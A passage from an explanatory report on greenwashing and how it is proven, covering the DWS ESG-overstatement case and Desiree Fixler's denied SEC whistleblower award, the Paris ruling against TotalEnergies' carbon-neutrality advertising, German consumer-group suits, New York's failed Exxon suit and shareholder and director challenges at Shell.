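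The contrast with Norway comes largely from who had to produce the evidence. The Norwegian authority could require Norrøna to justify its figures, whereas the American customers had to identify a misleading statement before their case could proceed, which is difficult when part of the evidence is behind a paywall.

### What became of the index

The coalition is now called Cascale, and Higg Inc. is called Worldly. *Telling it like it is*, an article from Consumption Research Norway (SIFO), a research institute critical of the index, attributes both name changes to the Norwegian ruling. The coalition discontinued the label for shoppers, but at the start of 2025 companies could still use the index in their dealings with one another. SIFO argues that this use may do more harm than the labels did, because it influences which fabrics companies choose. A consumer regulator has no power over this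 use unless the figures appear in an advertisement.

Much of the same data has gone into the clothing rules for the EU's planned Product Environmental Footprint, the method with 16 categories. According to SIFO, the coalition's members held a majority of the votes on the committee that drafted those rules, and paid a substantial sum for their seats. The European Commission's own research centre is responsible for checking whether the database is scientifically sound. If weak data pass that check, a company may be able to defend a T-shirt label against a regulator by citing an official EU method.

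## The DWS whistleblower and exaggerated sustainable investing

Quartz could catch H&M's reversed scores because the correct ones were on a public website. Investors had nothing similar to check in March 2021, when DWS, a German asset manager mostly owned by Deutsche Bank, reported that €459 billion, more than half of the money it managed for clients, was "ESG integrated". The day before the report came out, DWS fired its sustainability chief, Desiree Fixler. She says she had objected to the figure.

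### What "ESG integrated" meant

DWS used two environmental, social and governance (ESG) labels, "ESG dedicated" and "ESG integrated". Managers of dedicated funds had to follow rules about what they could buy. Managers of integrated funds could buy what they liked but were supposed to consider ESG risks first. At the end of 2020, DWS counted €75.6 billion as ESG dedicated, according to InvestmentNews' *Deutsche Bank's DWS rejects claims it overstated ESG assets* (2021).

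Outsiders can partly check a dedicated fund by comparing its published holdings with its rules. If the rules exclude coal, for example, the fund shouldn't hold a coal producer. But hardly any holding can contradict a claim of ESG integration. A manager who bought the coal producer may have studied the risk and decided that the shares were cheap enough, or may never have thought about it. Outsiders would need the firm's internal research notes, ratings and valuation models to find out which.

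Investment Week's *DWS rejects greenwashing allegations after SEC and BaFin launch probes* reports that DWS counted a strategy as integrated if it was actively managed and ESG data covered more than 90 percent of the portfolio. A manager could apparently have met that test without ever looking at the data. The €459 billion figure may therefore have been correct by DWS's definition and still have misled investors, who also read in the annual report that DWS had placed ESG "at the heart of everything that we do".

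### Fixler's objections

Fixler joined DWS in the summer of 2020. The Wall Street Journal reconstructed what followed from internal emails and presentations, in a story Fox Business reprinted as *Fired executive says Deutsche Bank's DWS overstated sustainable-investing efforts*. One of Fixler's first questions was how Wirecard, a German payments company, had ended up in an actively managed ESG fund. Wirecard had collapsed because more than $2 billion of its cash did not exist. Until the month of the collapse, DWS's rating tool had given it a B for business ethics, the second-highest score. DWS said the score came from standard third-party data.

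In November 2020 Fixler told the executive board that the tool also missed companies earning money from coal and fracking. Two weeks later the chief executive, Asoka Wöhrmann, told the annual meeting that DWS's process went far beyond previous industry standards.

Some of Fixler's colleagues privately agreed with her. In January 2021 the head of research, Francesco Curto, wrote of ESG integration, "We do risk management, and we do it badly." An internal assessment the next month found that "only a small fraction of the investment platform applies ESG integration". Curto later said he had been describing problems common to the whole industry, and Oliver Plein, who led the assessment, said it had also listed several strengths.

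DWS fired Fixler on 11 March. She says it was for being too vocal, and she sued for unfair dismissal. DWS said her office had not made the expected progress, and that an outside firm had found no substance in a complaint she filed after leaving. The emails don't establish why DWS dismissed her, but they support much of her criticism, because colleagues who had no dispute with the company had written similar things.

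### From the newspaper to the raid

The Journal published its story on 1 August 2021. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment firms, read the article and opened an investigation the same day. They contacted Fixler two days later, and she submitted a formal tip the day after that. The SEC later described these events in an order attached to Kohn and Yoder's *Petition for Review* (2026).

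On 26 August, DWS's shares fell by as much as 14.2 percent, their steepest drop since the start of the pandemic, on news that American and German authorities were investigating the company. DWS rejected the allegations and stood by its annual report. Deutsche Bank already had an outside monitor under an earlier agreement with the US Justice Department. In March 2022 the department extended the monitoring by nearly a year, partly because the bank had not promptly reported the whistleblower complaint, according to Willkie's *DWS discloses ESG investigations by US and German authorities* (2023).

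At the end of May 2022, about 50 prosecutors, police and officials from BaFin, Germany's financial regulator, raided DWS and Deutsche Bank. The prosecutors said they had evidence that DWS considered ESG criteria in only a minority of investments, contrary to its funds' sales prospectuses. DWS announced Wöhrmann's departure the day after the raid. Morningstar notes that he had also faced criticism over unrelated matters, including his use of a private email account, so the raid may not have been the only reason he left.

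### What the SEC found

In September 2023 DWS's American subsidiary agreed to pay $19 million over its ESG claims, without admitting or denying the findings. It paid another $6 million in a separate case about anti-money-laundering controls.

The subsidiary had published a policy requiring its analysts to include important ESG risks in their valuation models, recommendations and research reports. According to the SEC's order *In the Matter of DWS Investment Management Americas, Inc* (2023), some senior portfolio managers had never heard of the policy or were unsure whether it applied to them. In 2018 and 2019 the team responsible for the policy was one employee in Frankfurt, who made occasional spot checks without formally recording them. When a larger team sampled research notes from 2020, only about 54 percent of those on shares and 21 percent of those on bonds and similar investments mentioned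 ESG criteria. The subsidiary still left the policy on its website and did not change what it told prospective clients.

DWS had also paid a trade magazine to publish an interview titled "When ESG is in your DNA", in which a senior executive said that every DWS investment team used the firm's ESG ratings to make decisions. The firm's marketing reviewers had changed "every" to "most" before publication, but the magazine printed "every" and DWS did not notice.

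The SEC found that senior managers at DWS could not know whether their staff were following the ESG policy. It did not claim that analysts had ignored ESG whenever their research notes omitted it, since an omission does not prove that. Fixler and the Journal had obtained internal records that outsiders could not see, but in many cases the records needed to check DWS's claim did not exist. The SEC could still act because the law forbids advisers to make misleading statements, even through simple negligence, and separately requires them to have procedures to prevent such statements.

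DWS's *Statement following U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Settlements* presents the case as a matter of paperwork. It points out that the SEC found no misstatement in the company's financial disclosures or fund prospectuses, and did not find that staff had failed to consider ESG. That is a fair reading of the order, and fairer than the SEC's press release, in which an official said that investment professionals had "failed to follow" the advertised process. But the order covered only the American subsidiary, so it does not vindicate the parent company's annual report. DWS also said the order made clear that there was no intent to defraud, but the SEC made no finding about intent and wrote that it did not need to prove it.

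### The German fine

Frankfurt prosecutors fined DWS €25 million on 2 April 2025. They had initially suspected prospectus fraud, but the fine was for what DWS (2025) calls a "negligent infringement" involving its documentation, controls and marketing. IPE reports that the prosecutors objected to DWS's advertising between mid-2020 and January 2023, particularly the claims that it was a "leader" in ESG and that "ESG is an integral part of our DNA". The prosecutors said neither claim matched reality because the company was still changing how it worked.

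BlueTriton defended slogans like these as puffery. The prosecutors took them as a claim to investors that sustainability was already built into the way DWS operated, which the company's records could contradict. No court tested that reading, because DWS accepted the fine and said only that its marketing had been "sometimes exuberant". Neither authority announced a finding on the €459 billion that Fixler had challenged. DWS has since dropped the "ESG integrated" label, according to Claims Journal's *Deutsche Bank's DWS Pays $27M in German Greenwashing Case* (2025).

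The fine did not affect DWS's results for the quarter, because the company had already set the money aside. AFP's *Deutsche Bank asset manager DWS fined 25 mn euros for 'greenwashing'* (2025) reports that Greenpeace called it the highest greenwashing penalty ever imposed in Germany. An editorial in the German financial daily Börsen-Zeitung, *DWS was not the only one to lay it on too thick*, agreed that DWS deserved a large fine but said the prosecutors had overdone the investigation.

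BaFin's separate inquiry was still open when the prosecutors finished, according to Responsible Investor's *DWS fined €25m by Frankfurt prosecutors over ESG failings*. BaFin does not appear to have announced a result since.

### Why Fixler received no reward

Under the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, a whistleblower who voluntarily gives the SEC original information is entitled to an award if it leads to penalties of more than $1 million. The award is between 10 and 30 percent of the money collected, which in the DWS case would have been $1.9 million to $5.7 million. Wanamaker (2026) reports in *Media-First Deutsche Bank Whistleblower Denied SEC Award* that Fixler spent more than 100 hours over two years helping the investigators.

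On 9 April 2026, the SEC refused to pay Fixler an award. Under its rules, information is voluntary only if the whistleblower submits it before the SEC or certain other authorities ask about the subject. The SEC had contacted Fixler on 3 August 2021 and her form arrived on 4 August, a day too late to qualify. Two days before the refusal, the SEC had awarded another whistleblower more than $50 million, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC Awards Whistleblower Over $50 Million for Enforcement Tip* (2026).

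Fixler argued that "voluntary" normally means of one's own free will, and that SEC staff had repeatedly told her that her cooperation was voluntary. The SEC answered that its staff can't promise awards and that the rule exists to make people come forward early. It added that she had known about the misstatements since at least March and could have filed a tip before speaking to the Journal. Her lawyer, Stephen Kohn, says whistleblowers go to the press because SEC investigations can stay secret for years and publicity makes governments act. Wanamaker, who reports Kohn's view, works at his law firm, but the DWS case supports the point about publicity, since the SEC opened its investigation on the day it read the article. Still, Fixler could have done both by going to the SEC first and the newspaper the next morning.

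Fixler appealed in May 2026. Rogers's *John Doe v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2026), a ruling on a similar case in the same court, suggests how her arguments may fare. The court held that telling a journalist does not count as telling the SEC. It declined to decide whether the SEC had misread the word "voluntarily", because Doe had not raised that point with the agency in time. Fixler did raise it, so the court could have to decide it in her appeal. Doe also won a reconsideration of his request for an exemption, because the SEC had rejected it in a few stock sentences. That helps Fixler less, since the SEC gave detailed reasons for refusing her an exemption. In September the court upheld the SEC's refusal of an award to another man, who had tipped off a journalist about possible bribery, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Upholds SEC Denial Of Whistleblower Award*.

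Reporting a problem only to one's employer does not earn an award either. In May 2026 the same court ruled against a woman who had complained internally but had not told the SEC within 120 days, as Bloomberg Law's *Whistleblower Who Reported Internally Loses Bid for SEC Award* (2026) reports. These rules apply to insiders at any company that misleads investors, including AI companies.

In 2018 the US Supreme Court limited Dodd-Frank's protection against dismissal to people who have reported to the SEC, which Fixler had not done when DWS fired her. Germany's Whistleblower Protection Act took effect only in 2023. According to DLA Piper's *Whistleblower protection* (2023), the act presumes that a disadvantage suffered after a report is retaliation, so the employer has to prove otherwise. But the employee still has to show a loss. Heuking (2026) describes two managers who reportedly claimed about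 €4 million each after their employer passed them over for promotion. The Braunschweig Labour Court found that they had not shown that a reprisal had caused them any damage, and their appeal failed.

Gordon's *Fixler 'won the battle' on ESG against DWS, Robert Eccles says* quotes Eccles, an Oxford professor and friend of Fixler, describing her position as "lots of fame but not lots of fortune".

### Fund cases without a known whistleblower

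The SEC can also find such cases without help from insiders, by inspecting the investment advisers it registers. In 2022 it settled with BNY Mellon for $1.5 million and Goldman Sachs for $4 million, according to Stradley Ronon's *SEC Continues to Focus on ESG*. Neither case has a publicly known whistleblower, but either may have had one, since the SEC keeps tipsters' names secret.

Goldman's failing resembled DWS's. Goldman at first had no written policy for ESG research on some of the products it sold as ESG investments, and later did not follow the policy it adopted (Seward & Kissel, 2022). The BNY Mellon case, like the DWS one, was based partly on answers to questionnaires from prospective clients. Arnold & Porter's *ESG, Whistleblowing, and Compliance Programs* (2023) points out that companies usually check such answers less carefully than a prospectus.

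Outsiders had a better chance of checking the claim in a 2024 case against Invesco. The company had said that between 70 and 94 percent of its assets integrated ESG factors. FindKnowDo's *IA Fined for Misstatements on ESG Marketing* reports that these figures included many passive exchange-traded funds, which follow an index and in this case did not consider ESG at all. An outsider who knew how much of Invesco's assets were in such funds might have seen that the percentage was too high.

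None of these firms was among those least interested in ESG. According to The D&O Diary's *Deutsche Bank Unit Hit with SEC Penalties Over ESG Claims* (2023), the SEC's ESG task force had pursued companies that made exaggerated claims and had nothing to pursue at companies that made none.

The SEC may be less likely to bring such cases now. Its enforcement division has lost hundreds of staff in two years, according to Law360's *SEC's Top Cop On Building A 'Nimble' Enforcement Division*. The division has also begun to prioritize fraud over technical violations, a change that Hodgkins, in *SEC's History Undercuts Its 'Back To Basics' Rationale*, links to a drastic decline in enforcement. The DWS case rested on negligence and missing procedures, so it would probably have been a low priority under this policy.

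The EU's markets authority issued rules in 2024 on when a fund may put "ESG" or "sustainable" in its name. The rules make some claims easier to check, but they would not have stopped DWS from calling €459 billion "ESG integrated", because that was a company-wide total, not a fund name. Consumer groups can challenge individual products. One in Baden-Württemberg, Germany, sued DWS over a climate technology fund, and DWS settled by agreeing to stop advertising certain features of the fund as sustainable.

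## TotalEnergies and consumer-law suits over climate advertising

The consumer group that sued DWS over its climate fund did not need a whistleblower, because the advertising was public. Three environmental groups also used consumer law against the French oil company TotalEnergies. On 23 October 2025 a Paris court ruled that the company had misled customers about its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050. The court compared what the company told customers with its stated plans, and needed no new measurements or leaked documents.

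### The case

In May 2021 Total changed its name to TotalEnergies and announced the change in a large campaign on television, in the press and online. Greenpeace France, Friends of the Earth France and Notre Affaire à Tous, a climate law group, sued in March 2022 over three sets of claims:

- The company aimed to be carbon neutral by 2050 and to become "a major player" in the energy transition.
- Fossil gas was cheap, emitted less than other fossil fuels and was an essential complement to renewable energy.
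- Biofuels cut carbon dioxide emissions by at least 50 percent compared with fossil fuels.

Much of the evidence was screenshots. A court officer had recorded the company's web pages and posts in January 2022, and the groups added later ones themselves.

The groups accused the company of misleading commercial practices. The Paris Judicial Court (2025) applied French rules based on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, the same EU law that Norway's regulator used against Norrøna. To count as a misleading commercial practice, a message had to be directly connected with promoting, selling or supplying a product to consumers. It also had to be false or likely to mislead an average consumer, through what it said or left out, and likely to lead that consumer to a decision about a purchase that he or she would not otherwise have made.

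### Sales pages and company news

The first condition decided much of the case. The directive does not cover messages that mainly serve another purpose, such as annual reports for investors. TotalEnergies argued that 38 of the 44 communications in the case fell outside it, mostly because they were news about the group and its strategy. The court went through all 44, with these results:

| Subject | Total | Lacked the contested wording | Had the wording but no direct link to a sale | Misleading |
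|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon neutrality | 30 | 18 | 9 | 3 |
| Fossil gas | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Biofuels | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

One video, posted on Facebook and Instagram in the summer of 2021, described gas as abundant, cheap and the fossil fuel that emits the least greenhouse gas. The environmental groups replied that methane leaks can make the total footprint of gas larger than that of oil or even coal. Satellite measurements could help to settle that dispute, but the court did not rule on it. The claim against the video failed because the court found that it explained TotalEnergies' new strategy and linked to a corporate page, not to an offer. The biofuel claims failed for the same reason.

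This distinction is defensible because a company has to be able to explain its strategy without every sentence counting as an advertisement. But a Facebook video reaches far more customers than an annual report, and it can improve a brand's image without mentioning a price. Jones Day's *Paris Judicial Court Dismisses Most of NGOs' Claims Against TotalEnergies* points out that many listed holding companies keep their corporate websites and social media accounts separate from those of the subsidiaries that sell to the public. Such a company can put its boldest claims on its corporate sites and accounts, where this law may not apply. AI companies also publish many of their safety commitments in policy documents rather than on the pages where they sell subscriptions.

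### Why three messages were misleading

The three misleading messages were all on the website where a TotalEnergies subsidiary sells gas and electricity to French households. One announced the new name alongside offers such as charging a car at home with green electricity. Another was on a page called "The 5 good reasons to choose us", which invited readers to subscribe by phone, and the third was in a section called "Why choose us".

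TotalEnergies argued that an "ambition" is only a hope, but the court found that "ambition" and "commitment" mean the same thing to a consumer. The company also argued that no agreed definition of carbon neutrality applies to a single business. To interpret the advertising, the court turned to the board's report for the May 2021 shareholders' meeting, on which the campaign was based. The report tied the company's ambition to the Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty under which states try to limit global warming, and the advertising included the phrase "together with society". The court concluded that the company was using "neutrality" in the treaty's sense, meaning the balance of emissions for the whole planet. Osborne Clarke's *Communication on carbon neutrality ambitions Challenges and risk* (2025) notes that the court used a corporate document to interpret the advertising even though it treated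 purely corporate messages as not covered by consumer law.

The court then compared that meaning with the company's plans. In 2021 the International Energy Agency had published a path to net zero by 2050 that included no investment in new oil and gas fields beyond projects already committed to. TotalEnergies forecast that its energy production, including electricity, would grow by 4 percent a year between 2023 and 2030, or almost a third in total. It told the court that new oil projects were necessary. It also said in its defence that it was developing new oil and gas projects, so nobody had to investigate this.

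The judges objected that the advertising did not tell customers that TotalEnergies had its own scenario, in which it would keep investing in oil and gas. Customers could therefore believe that buying from TotalEnergies helped build a low-carbon economy in the way scientists recommended. The judges declined to decide whether the company's plan could lead to carbon neutrality.

The judgment is weakest on whether the messages affected what people bought. TotalEnergies had commissioned a survey in which price was the decisive factor for French energy customers. The court replied that customers increasingly consider environmental qualities too, but it cited no survey to support this. ClientEarth had paid for polling in the Polish coal case, and a stricter court might have expected the same here. *Switching off greenwashing*, a 2026 complaint by BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, against TotalEnergies,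 Shell, ENGIE and Eni Plenitude, reports that TotalEnergies charges €17 more per 100 litres for its "Bio Premium Thermogreen" oil than for the standard oil. That suggests some customers will pay more for a greener product, but not necessarily that a promise about 2050 influences them.

### A small penalty and two accounts of who won

The court awarded each group €8,000 in compensation and the three together €15,000 in legal costs, a total of €39,000. It ordered TotalEnergies to take down the one misleading message that was still online and to link to the ruling from the subsidiary's home page for 180 days, with a penalty of up to €10,000 for each day it was late in doing either. The court refused the groups' request that the company's future climate advertising carry a warning that fossil fuels are the main cause of climate change.

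Columbia Law School's *Greenwashing on Trial* calls the judgment the first in which a court held a major oil and gas company accountable for greenwashing its climate strategy. Jones Day, which represented TotalEnergies, emphasises that the court dismissed most of the claims, found only 3 of 44 communications misleading and ordered the removal of a single statement.

Both accounts are accurate, but "3 of 44" makes the company's position look better than it was. More than half of the 44 messages did not contain the wording the groups had challenged. Only three both contained it and were meant to sell something, and the court found all three misleading. Still, the ruling did not affect most of the 2021 campaign. TotalEnergies said it would not appeal, so no higher court will review the court's reasoning in this case.

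### Airlines, hamburgers and mobile phones

Airlines had already lost similar cases over carbon offsets. According to Columbia Law School, the Amsterdam District Court ruled in 2024 that the Dutch airline KLM lacked adequate, verifiable evidence for the offsetting claims in its "Fly Responsibly" campaign. Under this test, a court only has to decide whether the airline can support what it told passengers, not how much carbon an offset project saved.

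In Germany, the environmental group Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH) has made such suits routine. It first warns a company and asks for a binding promise to stop, then sues if the company refuses. In 2025, McDonald's said on its website that it would be climate neutral by 2050, including its supply chain. After DUH's warning, it changed the wording but would not promise to stop using the original permanently, so DUH sued it in Munich. Terra Daily's *German court bans McDonald's from making climate claim* reports that McDonald's then accepted DUH's legal claim without contesting it. If McDonald's breaks the ban, it faces a fine of up to €250,000, and its managers could go to jail for up to six months. McDonald's denied that it had deliberately deceived anyone and criticised DUH's "increasingly confrontational litigation strategy".

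Other companies lost court cases over similar promises in 2026. Mittelstand Cafe's *Deutsche Umwelthilfe erwirkt Gerichtsurteil gegen den Chemiekonzern Bayer wegen Greenwashing-Versprechen* (2026), a reprinted press release from Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH), reports a judgment against the chemicals company Bayer, which had advertised a balanced carbon account for its whole value chain from 2050 without plausibly explaining how it would get there. On 4 December, DUH announced that a Düsseldorf court had barred the phone company Vodafone from saying it is aiming for net-zero emissions across its value chain by 2040 unless it adequately explains what that means and how it will do it.

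Deutsche Umwelthilfe (DUH) also sues over products. *Energieversorger NEW darf fossiles Erdgas nicht als Ökogas bewerben* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a Düsseldorf court stopped a utility called NEW from selling fossil gas as "Ökogas" (eco-gas). NEW had made the claim in its description of a product it was selling, whereas the claims about gas in Paris had failed because no sale was involved. DUH's *Umweltlügen von Wirtschaftsverband gestoppt* reports that in November DUH won a ruling against a fuel industry association that had called oil-fired heating "fit for the future", and that it began proceedings against ten companies over their gas advertising.

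Some of these victories are less informative than others. McDonald's gave in and the fuel association lost by default, so neither case tested the arguments on both sides. The accounts of the Bayer, Vodafone and NEW rulings come from DUH, which has an interest in making its wins sound broad. Still, the cases show that a group with lawyers and internet access can remove many vague climate promises from German advertising, often without any technical evidence.

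### New York City's failed suit

American courts have been less receptive, as the Allbirds and H&M cases suggested. In 2021 New York City sued Exxon, Shell, BP and the American Petroleum Institute under its own consumer protection law. A trial judge dismissed the suit in January 2025, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal on 8 October 2026. The Climate Litigation Database's *City of New York v. Exxon Mobil Corp* summarises the reasons.

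The city's first complaint concerned advertising for three lines of petrol. Exxon, for example, had said its fuel helped people drive "cleaner, smarter and longer", which the trial judge considered too vague to suggest that petrol had nothing to do with climate change, according to Insurance Journal (2025). The appeals court held that "[n]ot even the least sophisticated consumer" would think the fuel let them drive without significant emissions. Like the trial judge, it also saw a contradiction in the city's case, which assumed that nearly everyone knows petrol causes climate change and yet claimed that the advertising had deceived them.

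This reasoning is persuasive about drivers who might think petrol is harmless, but there can't be many of them. A driver who knows that petrol pollutes could still overestimate how much cleaner one brand is than another. The city made a related argument, that the companies should have stated how much the improved petrol reduced emissions, but the appeals court was not persuaded.

The city also complained that the companies had exaggerated their investments in clean energy and the climate benefits of natural gas. The court found that the city's law did not cover these statements because the companies had not made them in connection with a sale to consumers. The Paris court had rejected the claims about gas for almost the same reason, so the two courts disagreed less than the results suggest. The French groups won because they also challenged three messages on a website where customers could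 sign up.

Before the ruling, the climate law scholar Michael Gerrard said in Bloomberg Law's *NYC's Oil Deception Case Hinges on Reading of Ad Law* that a win for the oil companies could help them in other deception cases. The ruling may not help much, because the appeals court stressed that the city's law is narrower than consumer protection laws elsewhere. Kusnetz (2026) reports in *New Documents Add to Evidence in Climate Deception Case Against ExxonMobil* that Massachusetts is still pursuing a deception case against the company, with newly disclosed internal documents.

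### What the new EU directive changes

The Paris court relied partly on the Empowering Consumers for the Green Transition Directive, which took effect eleven months after the judgment. The judges reasoned that they should avoid reading the existing law in a way that would undermine the directive.

The directive bans some green claims outright, such as neutrality through offsets, by adding them to a blacklist of practices that are always unfair. Nobody has to show that a blacklisted claim affected a purchase, which was the point on which the Paris judgment was weakest. A company may still say that it pays to protect a forest, but not that the payment cancels out its product's emissions.

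DUH is already using the ban on offset claims against Swiss International Air Lines, a Lufthansa group airline that advertises "CO2-neutral" flying. Swiss bases this claim on both offset projects and alternative fuels. The ban covers the offsets, and DUH argues separately that the fuels can't make a flight fully climate neutral.

Courts judge promises about the future case by case. The company's plan must have dated targets and independent checks, be "detailed and realistic", and cover the resources needed to carry it out. The company must also make the independent expert's findings available to consumers. As in the Norrøna case, the company must produce evidence for its factual claims when a regulator asks.

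But a plan may not be a complete defence. TotalEnergies said it already had a plan, with indicators that outsiders checked and results that it published each year. Osborne Clarke concludes from the Paris ruling that even a company whose plan satisfies the directive must tell customers about anything important that qualifies the promise, such as continued investment in oil.

The directive also keeps a version of the distinction that protected most of TotalEnergies' campaign, because it defines an environmental claim as one made "in the context of a commercial communication". A court that reads this phrase as the Paris judges read the older law could still exclude a corporate video on social media. BEUC's complaint may test how far the new rules reach, since it covers net-zero promises, offsets and fossil gas at companies that sell energy to households. BEUC has asked the European Commission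 and national authorities to make the companies stop, fine them if they do not, and seek compensation for customers who paid more.

### What a court can establish about 2050

A court can establish what a company promised and how an ordinary customer would understand it. It can check whether the company has published a plan with funding and dates, and whether the advertising left out something important. If the company's own documents forecast more oil production, the court can compare them with a published path to net zero and see that they conflict.

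A lawsuit cannot establish whether TotalEnergies will keep its promise to reach net zero by 2050. The company might get there by a route that the International Energy Agency did not foresee, and a company with an excellent plan might abandon it in 2035. The Paris judges avoided this question by ruling only on what customers had been told. The new directive requires a plan to be realistic, so courts may have to go a little further. A judge could probably reject a plan that assigned no money to its main measure, but would find it much harder to choose between two experts' forecasts of energy demand in 2050.

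A ruling against misleading advertising also only requires a company to change its advertising. The Paris court ruled more than three and a half years after the groups sued, when two of the three misleading messages had already disappeared. TotalEnergies could comply by deleting a few paragraphs, without cancelling any oil projects. To make an oil company change its emissions, campaigners have to sue over the emissions themselves or the duties of its directors.

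## Shell and the attempts to enforce climate promises through company law

At Shell, campaigners have tried to change the business, not just its advertising. They have asked shareholders to vote for faster emissions cuts, sued the directors on the company's behalf, and sued the company for breaching a duty to the public. They have no binding win that still stands, though the Dutch Supreme Court could change that in 2027. These methods also differed in how much explanation they required from Shell.

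In 2021 Shell set a target of net zero emissions by 2050, including emissions from the fuel its customers burn. According to The Hague Court of Appeal's *Judgment of 12 November 2024* (2024), suppliers and customers account for about 95 percent of Shell's total emissions. Shell's interim targets for these emissions were to cut carbon intensity, meaning emissions per unit of energy sold, by 20 percent by 2030 and 45 percent by 2035, compared with 2016. Such targets do not limit total emissions, because a company that cuts its intensity by 20 percent and sells 25 percent more energy emits as much as before.

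### Shareholder resolutions

Shell is a British company. Under British law, investors with 5 percent of the votes, or a group of 100 shareholders with much smaller holdings, can put a resolution on the agenda of a public company's annual meeting. Follow This, a Dutch group founded by Mark van Baal, first used this right at Shell in 2016. Pension funds later co-filed resolutions with it.

These resolutions bind Shell only if they win 75 percent of the vote (Fortune, 2024). But under the UK's corporate governance code, a company must consult its shareholders when 20 percent or more vote against the board's recommendation. According to Governance Intelligence's *Shell shareholders vote against climate resolution*, Shell's chief executive, Wael Sawan, acknowledged after the 2023 meeting that the company had to consult shareholders and report back within six months.

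Here are the shares of votes in favour, for the investors' resolutions and for Shell's own climate strategy or progress report:

| Year | Investors' resolution | Shell's strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2.7% | – |
| 2020 | 14.4% | – |
| 2021 | 30.5% | 88.4% |
| 2022 | 20.3% | 80% |
| 2023 | about 20% | 80% |
| 2024 | 18.6% | 78.2% |
| 2025 | 20.6% | – |
| 2026 | about 13% | – |

Reuters' *Shell shareholders increase pressure for further climate action* treated the 2021 result as a sign of growing pressure. But the votes for the resolution and for the strategy it criticised add up to about 119%, so investors with nearly a fifth of the votes probably supported both. Those investors may have wanted tougher targets without wanting to overrule the board.

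In 2024 Shell weakened its 2030 intensity target to a range of 15 to 20 percent and dropped its 2035 target. Campaigners had hoped shareholder votes would hold Shell to its promises, but shareholders approved the new strategy by a large majority, according to Net Zero Investor's *Shell AGM*.

Investors have since asked for information instead of new targets. In the 2025 resolution, which the campaign group ShareAction supported, they asked Shell to disclose whether its demand forecast and sales targets for liquefied natural gas (LNG), and its new spending on gas, were consistent with its climate commitments (PRI, *Disclosure of LNG forecasts and investment alignment with climate targets*). ShareAction's *The journey of a climate resolution* reports that when a campaigner put this question at the meeting, the chair replied that Shell could move faster only if global demand changed. Almost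 four-fifths of the votes went against the resolution.

In 2026, Follow This and 21 institutional investors proposed a resolution asking how Shell's strategy would perform if demand for oil and gas declined. Reuters' *Shell shareholders reject climate activist resolution as they re-elect CEO, chairman* reports that it received even less support. BP's board refused to put a similar resolution to a vote, and IPE reports that the company's shareholders revolted.

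The resolutions have made Shell's directors answer questions in public, but the directors can answer in a sentence and don't have to produce documents. The resolutions have revealed more about Shell's investors. After the 2024 vote, voting records showed which investors had backed the resolution, according to Follow This' *Shell vote highlights asset managers' climate divide*. A pension fund's members can use those records to check whether an asset manager that advertises its concern for the climate votes accordingly.

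### The American rules

In the United States, investors may soon lose their federal right to file such resolutions. Under the SEC's Rule 14a-8, shareholders who own enough stock can require a company to put a proposal to a vote, according to Ballotpedia. Companies that wanted to leave a proposal out usually asked the SEC's staff to confirm that they would not object. The staff stopped answering most of these requests in November 2025 and stopped answering them altogether in August 2026, according to Keel, May and colleagues (2026) in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review*.

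On 16 September 2026 the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind the rule, which it now says exceeds its legal authority. State law and each company's governing documents would then determine what shareholders could propose. The SEC also wants to abolish the notices that investors file to set out their arguments to other shareholders before a vote, so the public might learn less even from campaigns that lose. Both changes were still proposals in September, with a 60-day comment period.

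Shareholders filed about 20 percent fewer proposals in the 2025–26 season and increasingly went to court when companies excluded one, according to a report summarised in Altiorem's *Shareholder proposals and corporate governance in a season of regulatory uncertainty*.

### Replacing directors at Exxon

Shareholders can also vote for different directors. Such a vote is binding and does not need a 75 percent majority. In May 2021 Engine No. 1, an investment firm with about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil's shares, ran four candidates for the company's twelve-member board. Three won seats, with votes from the index-fund managers BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street. Engine No. 1 had argued largely in financial terms, saying that ExxonMobil had earned poor returns and was unprepared for a fall in demand for oil.

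In January 2022 Exxon announced an ambition to reach net zero by 2050 in its own operations. This did not cover emissions from the fuel its customers burn. In October 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer Natural Resources, a big oil producer in the Permian Basin, for about $60 billion. The other nine directors on Exxon's board could outvote these three, who had not campaigned on a promise to stop producing oil.

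New directors can read board papers and question managers, which gives them better access than shareholders have. But they owe the company confidentiality, so the public learned little from the election about how Exxon made its climate decisions. Exxon also became more combative towards other shareholders, and in 2024 it sued two investors, including Follow This, over a climate resolution.

### ClientEarth's claim against the directors

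In 2023 ClientEarth, the charity that challenged the eco-label on Polish coal, used its 27 Shell shares to bring a derivative claim against Shell's eleven directors. In a derivative claim, a shareholder sues on the company's behalf, and any remedy goes to the company. The company itself normally decides whether to sue, so the shareholder needs a judge's permission to continue.

ClientEarth relied on two duties in the Companies Act 2006. Section 172 requires directors to act in the way they consider, in good faith, most likely to promote the company's success, having regard to matters that include the long term and the environment. Section 174 requires reasonable care, skill and diligence. ClientEarth argued that the directors had breached these duties in three ways:

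- They had set no target before 2050 for the absolute emissions from customers' use of Shell's products.
- They planned large investments in new oil and gas projects, which could lose their value as demand fell.
- They had not prepared a plan to comply with a 2021 Dutch court order to cut emissions.

The High Court refused permission in May 2023 and again in July, after a hearing. Trower (2023), in *ClientEarth v Shell Plc*, explains that section 172 depends on what the directors honestly believed, so a director who is honest but unreasonable does not breach it. Under section 174, ClientEarth had to show that the directors' decisions fell outside the range open to a reasonable board. The judge gave very little weight to its main evidence, a statement by one of its own lawyers, who collected other people's published views and said he had no expertise in climate science, economics or oil prices.

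He also found that ClientEarth had considered only climate risk, which directors must balance against many other commercial considerations. ClientEarth wanted the court to order Shell to adopt a strategy that complied with the directors' duties, but he found this too vague to enforce. He inferred from ClientEarth's small shareholding that its real aim was to advance its own policy agenda. Shareholders with about 0.17 percent of Shell's shares supported the claim, while 80 percent of the votes in 2022 had backed the board's approach.

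The judgment quotes an older ruling that "there is no appeal on merits from management decisions to courts of law". Courts have good reasons for this restraint. A judge who set Shell's strategy would then have to settle disputes about whether the company was following it. If 27 shares were enough to bring such a case, almost anyone who disagreed with a big company's strategy could take it to court.

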